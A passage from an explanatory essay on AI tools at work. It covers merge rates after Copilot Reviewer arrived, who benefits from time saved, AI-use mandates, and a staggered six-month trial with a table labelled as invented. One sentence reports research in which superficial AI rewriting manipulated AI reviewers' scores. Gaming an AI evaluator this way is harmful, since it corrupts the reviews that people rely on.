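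Most of the bots were simple programs that make routine changes according to fixed rules. Only 13 of the 119 bot accounts were AI agents, and they submitted 1.7% of all pull requests. Bot submissions that Copilot had reviewed were 21.5% less likely to get merged at any given moment, but the comparison was with all pull requests that Copilot had not reviewed, most of which came from people. Bots' changes may already have taken longer to get merged before Copilot Reviewer existed.

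The researchers also did not assign the tool at random. Maintainers may have started using Copilot because their projects were getting busier, in which case the first month's surge would be a reason for using it, not a result. A further check, which allows for people switching the tool on and off, adds little because the paper marks results as highly significant when their printed margins of error are too large for that.

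Still, a company that buys an AI reviewer should prepare for more submissions, at least at first, and keep its limit on work in progress. It should probably also ask authors to address the AI's comments before a person reviews the work, although this can go wrong too. In one project, an author's long exchange with Copilot Reviewer kept expanding the change until the maintainer complained that it seemed "to attempt to do everything at once". Authors may also learn to write for the AI. Xu and colleagues cite research on academic peer review in which superficial rewriting with AI could manipulate AI reviewers' scores.

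### Deciding openly what happens to saved time

None of these practices prevents people from filling the time they save with more work. Ranganathan and Ye, who watched this happen at an American technology company, recommend that organisations develop an "AI practice", meaning shared habits for when to use AI and when to stop. These habits include deliberate pauses, such as asking for a counterargument before making a major decision, and sequencing, which means holding notifications and finished AI output until a natural break. They also recommend protecting time for conversation, because people who work with AI all day may talk to their colleagues less.

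These ideas match what the researchers observed, but the researchers did not test them. The advice could easily fail if workloads stay the same. The programmer in the earlier example worked 50 hours a week to build 25 features. Adding half an hour of pauses a day would lengthen that week to 52.5 hours, and only building fewer features would shorten it.

A manager has to decide who gets the time AI saves. Suppose a team of ten saves 20 hours a week after subtracting the time spent checking and fixing the AI's work. The company could use those hours for more work, or give everyone half a day off every two weeks. If an hour of work costs $50, the team saves $1,000 a week, and the company could instead keep half of that and pay each person a weekly bonus of $50.

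A bonus for individual output encourages people to work longer, as in Jiang and colleagues' model, and to send coworkers work they haven't checked. A shared bonus based on the team's net saving weakens both incentives, because repairs reduce everyone's bonus. But it would reward a team for passing repairs to the legal department unless the company also counts the lawyers' hours.

Most evidence on shorter hours comes from studies that don't involve AI. In the best-known British trial, 61 employers cut working time for six months in 2022 without cutting pay, and 56 chose to continue. But the employers had volunteered, and there was no comparison group. The trial shows that some companies can afford shorter hours, but not that AI would make them affordable for others.

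Whatever the company chooses, it should tell employees before asking how much time they save. If they expect their answer to bring them more work or lead to someone losing a job, they have good reason to hide the time saved.

### Encouraging AI use without demanding it

Danish workers reported larger benefits from chatbots where employers encouraged their use, while the researchers who coined the term "workslop" blame it on blanket mandates to use AI. These findings could both be right, because Danish employers who encouraged chatbots often also provided a company chatbot and training, which help people do their own jobs better. A target for how many AI tokens employees use only pushes them to use more AI.

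However, the survey evidence against mandates is thin. The 2026 American survey that Osmonbekov covers linked sending workslop to encouragement, which includes much more than mandates. The link could also reflect more AI use at those workplaces.

Pushing people to use AI made more sense when few of them had tried it. Gergely credits Shopify's original leaderboard with getting engineers to experiment when the tools were weaker. In the 2025 memo that Willison quotes, Lütke pointed out that many people give up after one disappointing prompt, and he wanted colleagues to give each other feedback. That is still a good reason to train people and let them watch skilled users. Now that most people who work at a computer use AI, a usage target adds much less. Oxide encourages AI use but refuses to mandate it, which seems the better policy.

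### A six-month test that a firm could run

A firm can find out whether AI saves time overall by giving it to some teams before others. Suppose it has 24 teams of ten people who already use ordinary chatbots, and it wants to know whether to buy agents. It measures all the teams for a month, then draws lots. Eight teams get agents immediately, eight get them after two months, and the last eight wait until the six-month trial ends. Each month, the firm compares teams that have agents with teams that are still waiting. It should look at the first month with agents separately, since a surge like the one after Copilot Reviewer's arrival might not last.

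On a few random days each month, everyone in the firm records the time they spend on other people's work, as in the larger trial proposed earlier. Here they also sort this time by the team that sent the work, and record how long they spend producing and checking their own. They record repairs to already accepted work separately, and assign them to the team that produced it. Recipients who don't have to meet an output target decide which pieces of work to accept, and score them for importance on a scale the firm sets in advance.

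The table shows invented results for three firms. The hours are weekly changes per team of ten, compared with the teams still waiting.

| Invented results | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing and checking own work | −40 hours | −40 hours | −40 hours |
| Recipients' reading, correcting and answering | +8 hours | +30 hours | +30 hours |
| Repairs to accepted work | +4 hours | +15 hours | +15 hours |
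| Net change in hours | −28 hours | +5 hours | +5 hours |
| Documents sent | +20% | +60% | +60% |
| Accepted output, weighted by importance | +5% | 0 | +15% |

Users in all three firms save four hours each, so a survey of users would make the firms look equally successful. Firm A has a real gain, because recipients and repairs take up only 12 of the 40 hours saved and accepted output also rises. In Firm B, senders create slightly more work for others than they avoid, and they produce nothing extra that others can use. A manager who counted documents would still rate B above A.

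Firm C works the same hours as B but has 15% more accepted output. For a team that normally works 400 hours a week, that extra output would have taken about 60 hours before. C has therefore gained too, although it has also given its reviewers a lot more work and may need to hire more of them.

A test of this size can only detect large effects. If the standard deviation of net hours between teams is two hours per person a week, as in the earlier calculation for a trial of whole teams, a test with 24 teams could reliably detect a change of about 24 hours per team. That is enough to detect A's saving of 28 hours, but not to distinguish B's loss of five from no change. Measuring every team beforehand should help somewhat. The test would probably miss a loss as small as the average of 3.4 hours a month that recipients lost to workslop in the survey Osmonbekov covers. But B's managers would still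 learn that most of the 40 hours their staff seemed to save had disappeared.

The firm should also record everyone's total working hours, including evenings, because extra accepted output could come from longer days. It should keep tracking repairs for a few months after the test. And it should promise not to use time records in performance reviews, or people will report the hours they think their manager wants to see.
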